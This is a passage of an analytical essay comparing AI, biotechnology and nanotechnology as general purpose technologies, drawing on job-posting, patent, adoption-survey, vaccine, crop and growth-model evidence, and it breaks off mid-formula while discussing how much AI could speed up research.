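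CRISPR and nanotechnology lead only on research share, which is high mainly because so few non-research jobs mention them. In a comparison with patent records, technologies with lower Ginis and more research postings had more patents, in more patent classes, as expected. Technologies with a higher research share had fewer, so the lead that CRISPR and nanotechnology have on this measure may count against them. The job measures also helped to predict how many patents a technology would have five years later, even after accounting for its earlier patents, but they were less good at predicting the number of classes.

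In 2010, machine learning ranked in the middle of the technologies available, with 7,255 job postings and a Gini coefficient of 0.78. Its research postings had a Gini coefficient of 0.86. Only telecommunications looked like a general-purpose technology that year. By 2019, machine learning had 21 times as many postings as in 2010.

3D printing and the "internet of things" (everyday devices with network connections) also spread out, though they started more concentrated. In 2010, their Ginis were 0.91 and 0.87, close to nanotechnology's, but by 2019 they had fallen to 0.75 and 0.76. A high Gini therefore doesn't rule out wide use a decade later. Nanotechnology, however, stayed at 0.90, and its postings fell slightly, from 1,143 to 1,081. CRISPR had no postings in 2010 because nobody had yet turned it into a method for editing DNA.

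### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking compares a family of AI techniques with a single biotechnology tool. In one of the study's examples of a machine-learning job, the drug company AstraZeneca advertised for people with skills in machine learning, biotechnology, genomics and immunology to work on cancer data. None of those biological skills was on the list of 21, so the job counted towards AI but not biotechnology.

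Goldfarb and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to assess a technology apart from its cluster. To treat biotechnology the same way, they would have had to group the skills of genetic engineering. That group would have covered many more jobs, in drug companies, hospitals, universities, seed firms, food makers and chemical plants, but still few in banking, shops or transport. Machine learning would probably still have led, but by much less than the gap between 0.65 and 0.95.

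The nanotechnology count is clearly too low. If the nanotechnology research firms in the 2017 economic census replaced even one in twenty of their about 171,000 employees in a year, they would need to fill some 8,500 jobs, roughly eight times the 1,081 nanotechnology postings in the 2019 data. Most of the missing jobs presumably have titles such as process engineer or materials chemist. But the low count alone doesn't explain the high Gini. If employers had scattered 1,081 postings at random over a hundred industries, the Gini would have been only about 0.17. The actual Gini would fall substantially only if the missing jobs were in different industries from the postings that use the word "nanotechnology", which is plausible for jobs in chips and drugs.

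A second problem, specific to materials, is that job postings record where employers want a skill, but every industry can use a material while only a few hire people who know how to make it. Graham and Iacopetta (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, compare nanotechnology with steel, which they think economists have wrongly left off the list of general purpose technologies. Steel output in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium grew from about 125,000 tons in 1861 to 32 million in 1913. Shipbuilders used its strength to make lighter ships with more room for cargo, and engineers used it to build smaller, faster machines. A shipyard could buy steel without hiring anyone who knew how to make it, just as a sunscreen maker can buy nanoparticles without advertising for nanotechnologists.

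The AI figures have errors in the other direction, because employers put fashionable words in job advertisements. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that some listed skills may reflect an employer's plans more than its current use of a technology. Their example of an ordinary quantum-computing job is a security consultant at IBM, and 74% of the quantum-computing postings in 2019 also mentioned the internet of things. Their example for machine learning is a product manager at the software company Salesforce. Machine learning was at least as fashionable as quantum computing in 2019, so some of its 152,002 postings must be for people who would never train or run a model.

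Machine learning is also one of the less widespread technologies in the data cluster. Business intelligence, software that turns a company's records into charts and reports, had a Gini of 0.42, data mining 0.49 and data science 0.56. So part of the breadth the study found for the cluster comes from ordinary data analysis, much of which most people would not now call AI.

However, the definition of research probably put machine learning at a disadvantage. Three of its four skill groups concern laboratories or medicine, which suits CRISPR. An advertisement for someone to design neural networks could easily mention none of these skills. Goldfarb and colleagues say that undercounting research jobs does no harm if it affects all technologies alike, but that seems unlikely here. Machine learning still came first despite this probable disadvantage, which counts in its favour.

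Finally, the method ranks technologies, but nobody knows what Gini coefficient a technology needs to count as general purpose, or how to weigh the four measures against one another. The closest benchmark is telecommunications, which other economists had already classed as general purpose. In 2019, machine learning had more widely spread research jobs than telecommunications had in either year, but less widely spread jobs overall. This comparison is rough because, as Goldfarb and colleagues point out, telecommunications was a more mature technology.

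### What patents show

Biotechnology and nanotechnology do better in patent studies. The obvious candidate for a general purpose technology in biotechnology is Cohen and Boyer's gene-splicing method, which represents the field much better than CRISPR because so much of the later industry was built on it. Feldman and Yoon (2012), in *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, call it a credible general purpose technology. They compared its associated patents to a control group of similar origin, looking at how well the method combined with other technologies, how widely inventors could apply it and how sharply it broke with what came before. They conclude cautiously that patent data may make it possible to discern the traits of a general purpose technology, which supports their method of testing at least as much as it supports the case for gene splicing.

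The nanotechnology studies use a "generality" score based on citations. When a later patent cites an earlier one, this suggests that the later inventor built on the earlier idea. The score for a patent is

$$G = 1 - \sum_j s_j^2$$

where *s* is the share of its citations that come from patents in class *j*. A patent whose citations all come from one class scores 0, and a patent with citations from four classes in equal numbers scores 0.75. High scores therefore mean wide spread, whereas with the Gini it is low ones that do.

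Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham (2007), in *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*, calculated average scores for American patents granted from 1990 to 1993, using three ways of dividing patents into classes. For 1990, using the American patent office's own classes, nanotechnology scored 0.62, computers 0.61 and drugs 0.39. Using international classes, nanotechnology led computers by much more, 0.64 to 0.44. Over the four years and three classifications, nanotechnology scored higher than computers in ten of twelve comparisons and higher than drugs in all twelve. The drug figure counts against biotechnology, whose most valuable products are medicines, although most drug patents of that period covered conventional chemicals. Youtie and colleagues call their evidence limited because it rests on only about 300 to 400 early nanotechnology patents a year.

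Graham and Iacopetta extended the work to patents from 1976 to 2005 and used three definitions of a nanotechnology patent to check that the result didn't depend on the definition. Among patents granted between 1991 and 1995, the average score was 0.41 for all patents, 0.48 for information technology and 0.55 for nanotechnology. In the published article, Graham and Iacopetta (2014) again reported that later inventors cite nanotechnology patents across a wider range of fields than information technology patents. But AI is mostly software, which they also scored separately. Software patents granted between 1991 and 1995 averaged 0.56, about the same as nanotechnology. Among patents granted between 1996 and 2000, software averaged 0.53 and nanotechnology 0.49.

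The generality score also doesn't account for how many citations a patent receives. A patent with five citations from five classes scores higher than one with a thousand citations from three. Graham and Iacopetta therefore also calculated the share of new patents in each of 424 patent classes that cited at least one nanotechnology patent, and ranked the classes by that share. They did the same for information technology and for combustion engines, their example of a technology tied mainly to one industry.

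Nanotechnology's influence was spread evenly across patent classes but was small. When the classes are ranked by how much each technology influenced them, 7% to 9% of new patents at the 98th and 99th percentiles cited nanotechnology, compared with about 20% to 25% for combustion engines and 50% to 80% for information technology. The gap closed further down the ranking, and at the 90th percentile nanotechnology matched information technology. Nanotechnology's influence was growing quickly from a low base, but at the pace of the time it would have needed more than fifty years to match information technology in the top classes. Combustion engines were chosen as an example of a narrow technology, yet they had more than twice nanotechnology's influence in the classes each affected most, which counts against the case that nanotechnology is general purpose.

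The generality score itself is also open to some doubt. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied this kind of test to American patents from the 1920s and found that electrical inventions were less general than chemical and mechanical ones. Electricity was transforming factories in that decade, so the test may be measuring something other than economic breadth. Youtie and colleagues suspect that it favours technologies close to science. If so, it would favour nanotechnology, which is largely chemistry and materials science.

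Patents and job postings measure different things, so both sets of results can be right. An idea about nanoparticles can appear in patents for paint, batteries and bandages, and so score highly, while the companies that make those products hire very few people to work on it. Use matters more than citation for the effect on an economy, because a patent can be cited even if no one ever makes the product. The job-posting study is therefore better evidence of economic effect, despite its crude treatment of biotechnology. The patent studies mainly show that nanotechnology has more potential for wide use than its 1,081 job postings suggest.

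### Is the category too loose?

Some economic historians doubt that general purpose technologies form a real category. Alexander Field has argued that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have enormous effects, while something with countless uses, such as the felt-tipped pen, can be only a marginal improvement. Some scholars count only steam, electricity and perhaps computing as general purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, while others count many more.

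In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey defend the concept of a general purpose technology with a list of six characteristics. Such a technology works together with a cluster of supporting technologies and makes many new ones possible, some of which transform society, politics or the economy. It has no close substitutes, has a wide array of applications, and starts out crude and grows more complex. The felt-tipped pen does not qualify because there are plenty of other things to write with. Bekar and colleagues admit that the difference between general purpose technologies and the rest is "a matter of degree", but reply that the same is true of other useful categories, such as monopoly and competition, which are not separated by an exact number of firms. People can reasonably argue about when the electronic computer became a general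 purpose technology, though it clearly was not one in 1950 and clearly was in 1990.

This is a fair defence of using the term in economic theory, but it doesn't help much in ranking the three technologies. Bekar and colleagues say it was clear early on that both biotechnology and nanotechnology had the potential to qualify. They add that potential isn't enough, since hydrogen fuel cells had it too and nobody has made them efficient enough for wide use. Their own list includes railways, the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, so the category is probably broad enough to include AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

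Bekar and colleagues require that a technology have no close substitutes, meaning that its applications could not work, or even exist, without it, as a refrigerator could not run without electricity. This counts against AI in its present uses, because people can also do most of what firms now do with chatbots, such as drafting letters or summarising documents, though more slowly and at greater cost. Nanotechnology easily meets the requirement if it includes chips, since modern computing cannot run without them, but fails it if the term covers only coatings and particles. Biotechnology meets it for some medicines but not for others, such as insulin, which was available before engineered bacteria were used to make it. Measurements of how widely each technology has spread are therefore more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

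### Where firms use AI now

The job-posting data end three years before ChatGPT, and chatbots have made job postings a worse guide to where AI is used. In 2019, a company that wanted machine learning usually had to hire someone who understood it or buy software from a company that had hired such people. A restaurant owner can now use a chatbot without advertising a job. AI has become more like steel in this respect, so surveys of what firms use are a better source.

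These surveys show AI in use in every major sector, but at very different rates. In a September 2025 analysis of the US Census Bureau's business survey, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that about one in four firms in the information sector used AI to produce goods or services. That sector includes software and publishing, and its rate was roughly ten times that of hotels and restaurants. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found a similar pattern among firms with at least ten employees. In 2024, about 49% of those in information and communication used AI, compared with 31% in professional and scientific services and 6% in construction. Overall use in the EU rose from 13.5% of firms in 2024 to 20% in 2025, so it has probably risen even in the slower sectors.

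Anthropic has also matched samples of conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. In the first results, from February 2025, 37% of the conversations concerned computing and mathematical work, and 0.1% concerned farming, fishing and forestry. Programmers particularly favor Claude, so use of all chatbots would be less concentrated in computing. In January 2026 the company reported that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% a year earlier. The later figure pools all of Anthropic's samples, so it can only rise. It also counts a task even if very few of the people who do it use AI, so it is better evidence of how many kinds of work AI can be used for than of how much of that work AI does.

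Biotechnology, by contrast, is absent from most of the economy but standard in some parts of it. American farmers, for example, plant engineered varieties on 94% of their soybean land. AI use has not reached that level in any sector in these surveys.

A restaurant that uses a chatbot to write its menu counts as an adopter, even if it cooks and serves as before. The feedback loop can start only if firms in the applying sectors invent things they could not have made without AI, and the adoption surveys don't measure that. So far, the clearest examples of such inventions come from scientific research, including biotechnology.

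## How large the effects have been and could be

Comparing the effects of different technologies requires a common unit, because one that few industries use can save millions of lives, while one that every office uses may save each worker ten minutes a day. Economists normally use money, but the result depends heavily on the monetary value they assign to a life, as the Covid vaccines show.

Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* that developing and delivering the vaccines cost about $79 billion. The vaccines saved output worth 0.73% of world GDP by preventing illness and death among workers. They value the lives saved at 81.7% of world GDP, more than a hundred times as much.

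The first figure is small partly because it counts only the output lost until an employer fills the job, which takes about two months in rich countries and three elsewhere. The second uses the "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so economists value a life at $10 million. Benjamin and colleagues used about $10.5 million for the United States and scaled it by average income for other countries. Nobody paid these sums, and they don't appear in GDP. When the same health gains were valued at what health systems typically spend to gain a year of healthy life, the total was 7.3% of world GDP.

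Scaling the value of a life by income also makes a technology's estimated benefit larger when the people it saves are richer. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports estimates in which a statistical life is worth $60,000 in Afghanistan and $9.4 million in Switzerland.

AI has a similar problem, because much of its use is free. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that American consumers gained $97 billion in benefits in 2024, most of which is missing from GDP. Because such conversions are so unreliable, it is better to compare lives with lives and output with output where possible.

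### Three grades of change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, avoid money and ask how far a technology changes society. They thought people were using "transformative AI" too loosely, and divided it into three grades:

- Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to war.
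- Transformative AI could bring such change to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. One key sign would be a rise in productivity throughout the economy.
- Radically transformative AI could also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, such as income and health, as much as the farming or industrial revolutions did.

A change is practically irreversible if no group, however motivated, could undo it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone doubt that any technology has reached the top grade alone. They note that the industrial revolution came from a cluster of technologies, but add that AI is arguably a cluster too.

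The grades can also be applied to other technologies, but they measure how much a technology changes society, not how much it benefits people. A vaccine that ends a pandemic could save millions of lives and still rank below the atomic bomb, because it mostly lets people return to the way they lived before.

### Lives saved by Covid vaccines

The best-known estimate of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They modelled the spread of the virus in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and adjusted the model until it reproduced the reported deaths. Without vaccines, the model produced 14.4 million more deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. When they fitted it to excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number, the difference rose to 19.8 million.

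Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, arrived at 2.5 million deaths prevented over almost four years, a total they kept in the journal version of 2025. They used multiplication in place of a model of the epidemic. For each age group, they calculated

$$L = N \times P \times F \times E$$

where *N* is the number of people, *P* is the share who would have caught the virus without vaccination, *F* is the share of infected people who would have died, and *E* is the share of those deaths that the vaccine prevents. In a group of a million people, with *P* at 20%, *F* at 1% and *E* at 75%, vaccination saves 1,500 lives.

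About 1.1 million of the 2.5 million deaths that Ioannidis and colleagues estimate were prevented fall in the period before the Omicron variant, which roughly matches the year that Watson and colleagues studied. For that year, the lower estimate is about a thirteenth of 14.4 million. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that only 20% of people would have caught the virus by November 2021 without vaccines, but doubling that share would add only about a million lives, so this assumption explains little of the gap. They think Watson and colleagues set the death rate among infected old people too high and relied on measurements of vaccine protection taken before it had worn off. The larger estimate also includes indirect effects, such as vaccinated people passing on the virus less often, which account for about a fifth of the deaths prevented and are left out of the lower estimate.

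The larger estimate is probably too high, for a reason that Watson and colleagues acknowledge. Countries such as Britain lifted restrictions because most people had been vaccinated, but the model assumes they would have lifted them even without vaccines, and millions die in that scenario. Real governments would have kept some restrictions. Part of the vaccines' benefit was therefore freedom and reopened businesses, which the model counts as lives saved.

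But 2.5 million looks too low. Ioannidis and colleagues cite one study that found 1.6 million lives saved in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023, and another that found 1.2 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. Those two figures add up to 2.8 million, which exceeds the worldwide estimate without counting the United States or India. The true number is probably several million, most of them people over 60. Even with 2.5 million deaths prevented, the method that produced 81.7% of world GDP would still give about a tenth, while the vaccines cost about a thousandth.

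### Crops and the size of the biotechnology industry

Engineered crops have had large effects on some farms but a small effect on the world economy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that, on average, adopting the crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. Some of the difference may be due to the farmers rather than the crops, since better farmers may have switched first.

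Hansen and Wingender (2022), in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, avoided that problem by comparing whole countries. Engineered cotton, maize, soybeans and rapeseed went on sale in 1996, but there was no commercial engineered wheat or rice, and many countries banned growing any engineered crops. They could therefore compare crops with and without engineered varieties, in countries with and without bans, before and after approval. A drought or a new farm subsidy that affects all of a country's crops equally does not distort this comparison.

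Hansen and Wingender found that engineered crops added about $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019, less than 0.05% of world GDP. Without these crops, farmers would have needed 3.4% more cropland, an area the size of Spain, to grow as much. The gains were largest in warm, poor countries, where pests and weeds do more damage. In countries with America's climate and income, they found no effect on maize or soybean yields, so American farmers must have adopted the crops mainly for other reasons, such as easier weeding. Ending all bans on engineered crops would have added another $69 billion.

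Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that GM crops raised farm income by $385 billion over 29 years, or about $13 billion a year. Brookes works for a consultancy, PG Economics, but his annual average is well below Hansen and Wingender's figure, partly because it includes the early years and covers only farmers' incomes.

Consumers gain too, though not much. Barbosa, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies*, modelled a world in which every country allows genetically modified crops. Potential soybean yields rose by 82% on well-equipped farms and 136% on basic ones, but soybean prices fell by only 3.6% and crop prices overall by 1.3%. In Brazil, farmers' wages fell by 2.6%. These results are preliminary, and the model leaves out animal feed, which uses much of the world's maize and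 soybeans.

Biotechnology's 5% share of US GDP suggests a larger effect than those described above, but it measures spending, which can be high even when a product improves little on what it replaced. Engineered insulin, for example, earned billions despite being only a small improvement. On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, biotechnology has been narrowly transformative in medicine, where many drugs and vaccines have no other source. Genetically engineered crops are a doubtful case, because the world could do without them by farming additional land about the size of Spain.

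### Nanotechnology's best evidence

The lives saved by mRNA vaccines are an effect of nanotechnology as well as biotechnology, since those vaccines need lipid nanoparticles. Many countries relied on vaccines that contain none, such as AstraZeneca's, so nanotechnology contributed to only some of the lives saved by Covid-19 vaccination.

Other nanomedicines have had smaller effects. One of the most successful, Abraxane, packs the cancer drug paclitaxel into protein particles about 130 nanometres across, slightly over the usual size limit. In a trial of 861 people with advanced pancreatic cancer, adding it to the standard drug raised median survival from 6.7 to 8.5 months.

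Chips matter much more to output. According to the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, American labour productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, twice the earlier rate, and information technology accounted for about half of that. Growth then fell back to about 1.6%. But chipmakers got their main features below 100 nanometres only in the early 2000s, so computing's biggest measured boost to the economy came mostly from chips with features too large to count as nanotechnology.

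Smartphones, cloud computing and modern AI came later and depend on nanoscale chips. No country could now give up those chips without enormous harm, so nanotechnology reaches the middle grade for breadth and irreversibility, but without the rise in productivity that should accompany that grade. If chips were excluded, nanotechnology might not reach even the lowest grade.

### What AI has changed so far

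AI has changed programming more than any other work, but even there the gains are smaller by the time they reach customers. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and demand for software may not have grown at all.

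There is a similar gap between companies' use of AI and its reported effect on their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures rely on managers' own judgements, and many managers would find it hard to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed profits that year.

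The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from young workers' employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while older workers in the same jobs were largely unaffected. Their August 2026 update found that the young workers' employment was 19% below that of their peers, but it found no widespread displacement.

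Rising interest rates could explain part of this. American software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022, before most of them had used a chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing more and less exposed workers within the same firm in the same month. That removes any shock that hits the whole firm equally, but not one that hits junior programmers harder than junior accountants. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and found that chatbots had almost no effect on average pay or hours.

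Both findings can be true. Firms can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of existing staff, and an average over all ages can hide a fall among the youngest. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found that junior employment shrank in American firms that adopted generative AI, mostly through slower hiring. AI has probably kept some young people from getting a first job, but its effect is likely to be smaller than 19%.

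AI's demonstrated benefits to health are much smaller. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than the standard method and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. That is a good result, but no estimate of lives saved by AI comes near even the lower figure for vaccines.

AI is probably now narrowly transformative in programming. When the research organisation METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers, many withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. This made the results unreliable but suggests they wouldn't willingly give AI up. The middle grade would require a broad rise in productivity, which nobody has yet clearly traced to AI. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* doubts that AI will ever match electricity, and argues that the move from offline life to the mobile internet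 changed more for consumers than the move from Google searches to AI prompts. This is a fair assessment of the present, but it compares the internet after 25 years with chatbots after a few.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The most influential low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, a standard result which implies that if a technology cuts costs in some tasks, productivity rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving.

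Acemoglu calculated the share of tasks, about 4.6%, by multiplying two figures. The first was the share of the economy made up of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had judged a language model could speed up considerably, which was 19.9% by his weighting. The second was Svanberg and colleagues' estimate that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within the period.

For the saving, he averaged two experiments. In one, professionals finished writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, and in the other, customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. The average is 27%, but it applies only to labour, which is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The calculation is then

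$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered the figure to 0.53% because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check. With the extra investment that AI would attract, he expected GDP to rise by roughly 1% to 1.5% over the decade.

The 23% is the weakest input, because Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision and assumed that a firm would have to pay for its own system, such as a camera that checks the ingredients in a bakery. A bakery can now show a photograph to a chatbot it already pays for. The 19.9% is also out of date, since it leaves out most of what software built around a language model can do. Eloundou and colleagues put the share of exposed tasks at around half when such software is included.

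If half of tasks are exposed and firms can profitably automate half of those, productivity rises by 3.6% over ten years, using Acemoglu's figure of 27% for the saving in labour costs. If AI saves 50% instead, productivity rises by 6.7%, or about 0.65% a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached a similar figure, 0.68 percentage points a year, by putting other published inputs into the same formula. Anthropic estimated 1.8 points from the time Claude appeared to save in users' conversations, then cut this to roughly 1 point after allowing for tasks Claude failed.

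These higher estimates depend on the assumption that time saved on a task becomes output, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that much of it doesn't. Acemoglu's figure now looks too low, but productivity growth of half a point to one point a year would still be an ordinary technological boom, about the size of the one that computers produced after 1995. The formula covers only the gains from using AI to do existing tasks more cheaply. Much larger effects would have to come from something it leaves out, such as discoveries made by AI.

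### How growth could explode

Models of explosive growth begin with research. In a common version, technology improves at the rate

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta R A^{-\beta}$$

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research, *δ* is a constant, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated *β* at about 3 for the American economy. Research then has to grow three times as fast as technology just to keep progress steady. American research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which fits technological growth of about 1.3%. A country can't increase its number of scientists by 4% a year for ever, so on this model growth eventually slows.

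If AI can do all work, including research, the number of researchers depends on the number of machines, *K*. Output is then *AK*, and if people save a fraction *s* of it to build more machines, the number of machines grows at the rate *sA*. More machines speed up research, and the resulting better technology speeds up the building of machines. The table shows yearly growth rates on one path that satisfies these equations exactly, with *β* = 3 and no wear on the machines.

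| Years from the start | Technology | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| 25 | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| 37.5 | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| 43.75 | 16% | 64% | 80% |

In the model, each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before, and growth becomes infinite after 50 years. That can't happen, so the model must fail before then, but growth could become very fast first.

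If AI replaced only researchers, growth would jump and then fade. With people still doing all the other work, and capital earning about a third of income, the stock of machines would grow only about one and a half times as fast as technology. With *β* at 3, it would need to grow three times as fast to keep growth from fading. Research on AI itself may be an exception, because more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. This loop speeds up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Estimates by researchers at Epoch AI fall both above and below that threshold.

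Bottlenecks can stop the explosion even if AI does most tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat output as a combination of tasks that can't easily stand in for one another. A simple case is

$$Y = \left[\frac{s}{X} + \frac{1-s}{Z}\right]^{-1}$$

where *X* is the amount of each automated task, *Z* is the amount of each remaining task, and *s* is now the automated share, with *X* and *Z* both starting at 1. If *X* becomes infinite, *Y* rises only to 1/(1 − *s*). Unlimited free programming, at 2% of the economy, would raise output by about 2%. Automating half the economy would double output, or quadruple it if all the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks. Spending also shifts towards whatever is still scarce, which is why farming now makes up about 1% of American GDP despite its enormous gains in productivity.

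Explosive growth requires AI and robots to take over nearly all work, including the physical work of building factories and running experiments, or to keep quickly taking over what remains. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections in 2023, among them regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that if AI can broadly replace human labour, growth about ten times today's rate is plausible, but that high confidence isn't justified. William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such an acceleration in economic data and found most of them missing, though his data predated ChatGPT.

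### Could the other two do the same?

For biotechnology, the closest equivalents are estimates of the monetary value of longer life. Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion to Americans. This figure relies on the same kind of valuation as the 81.7% for vaccines, and the model has no loop in which longer lives lead to ever faster progress. There is a weak loop, because healthier scientists can work longer. If biotechnology added ten years to a forty-year career, there would be 25% more researchers, and with *β* at 3 this would produce a one-time gain of about 8% in the level of technology.

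Molecular manufacturing looks more like the explosive case, because its factories could build more factories. Economists have paid it little attention, but the bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of its effect. Manufacturing is about 10% of American GDP, so making all manufactured goods free would raise output by about 11%, or 23% if factory workers moved to other jobs. If cheap materials and energy extended the effect to 30% of the economy, output would rise by 43%, or double if the workers moved to other jobs. These figures leave out products that nobody can make today, from which Drexler expected much of the benefit. In the growth model, nanofactories could supply machines as fast as anyone wanted them, but without AI, people would still have to do the research and design every product.

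## Whether AI speeds up biotechnology and nanotechnology

AI could also matter more than biotechnology and nanotechnology by becoming the main source of progress in both. The argument is that biology and materials science are limited mostly by thinking: choosing questions, designing molecules and interpreting results. Because AI can do this thinking cheaply, the argument goes, progress in both fields will come to depend mainly on AI, and most of their future benefits should be credited to AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a more general version of this argument, in which AI that can replace human researchers produces a century of technological progress in a decade.

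The argument could fail in several ways. Something other than a lack of thinking may hold these fields back. Checking AI's thinking may take much more work than producing it. Even if AI becomes necessary for progress, other things may remain just as necessary.

### Inventing ways to invent

In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches studied hybrid maize and called the technique behind it, double-cross hybridisation, "the invention of a method of inventing". Plant breeders had mostly been refining self-fertilised varieties. In the new technique, a breeder crosses two pairs of inbred lines, then crosses the offspring of one pair with the offspring of the other. The procedure let breeders make a new high-yielding variety for each locality, so it was worth far more than any single variety.

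Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, apply Griliches's idea to AI. Some research tools only make an existing process cheaper, while others change how a whole field works but are of no use outside it. Their example of the second kind is the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, which transformed biomedical science but has no obvious relevance to energy or aerospace. They expect deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, to be both a method of inventing and a general purpose technology, because research in many fields depends on classification and prediction.

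Recombinant DNA was also a method of inventing. It led to human insulin, growth hormone, a hepatitis B vaccine, engineered crops and the OncoMouse. Nanotechnology's equivalent is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which IBM researchers built in 1981 to see single atoms. Eight years later, other IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. So AI isn't the first technology of this kind, though it may be the broadest. It might also choose which experiments to do, a decision people make when they use gene splicing or microscopes.

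### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known forecast for biology comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. By powerful AI he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which could work on its own for weeks, direct laboratory equipment and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026. The 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives, so slow progress before then doesn't refute the forecast.

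Amodei estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR or a better microscope. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters, that many could have been made years earlier, and that many began as small projects that few people believed in.

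This evidence is weaker than it looks. Scientists who have made one discovery attract more money and better students, which helps them make another. Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA that took about 25 years to become a gene-editing tool. But biologists worked out what the repeats were for only after 2005, when they noticed that the DNA between them matched DNA from viruses. They could see the match because other people had sequenced enough viruses by then, so some of the delay was spent waiting for data.

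Amodei's estimate that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years also assumes that nearly everything else in medicine follows from the major discoveries and speeds up with them. If major discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues as before, progress speeds up by a factor of 5.5, and the same progress would take 9 to 18 years.

He names five things that limit what intelligence can do:

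- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a cleverer scientist, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Physicists have plenty of theories about particles, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- People impose limits, through laws, clinical trial rules and reluctance to change their habits.
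- Physical laws are absolute. A square centimetre of chip can hold only so many transistors before they become unreliable.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these over time, for example by developing cell models that can replace slow animal experiments. But he is very sceptical that it could deliver a hundred years of progress in one.

### How much of the time is thinking?

A simple formula shows why the waiting matters. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

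$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

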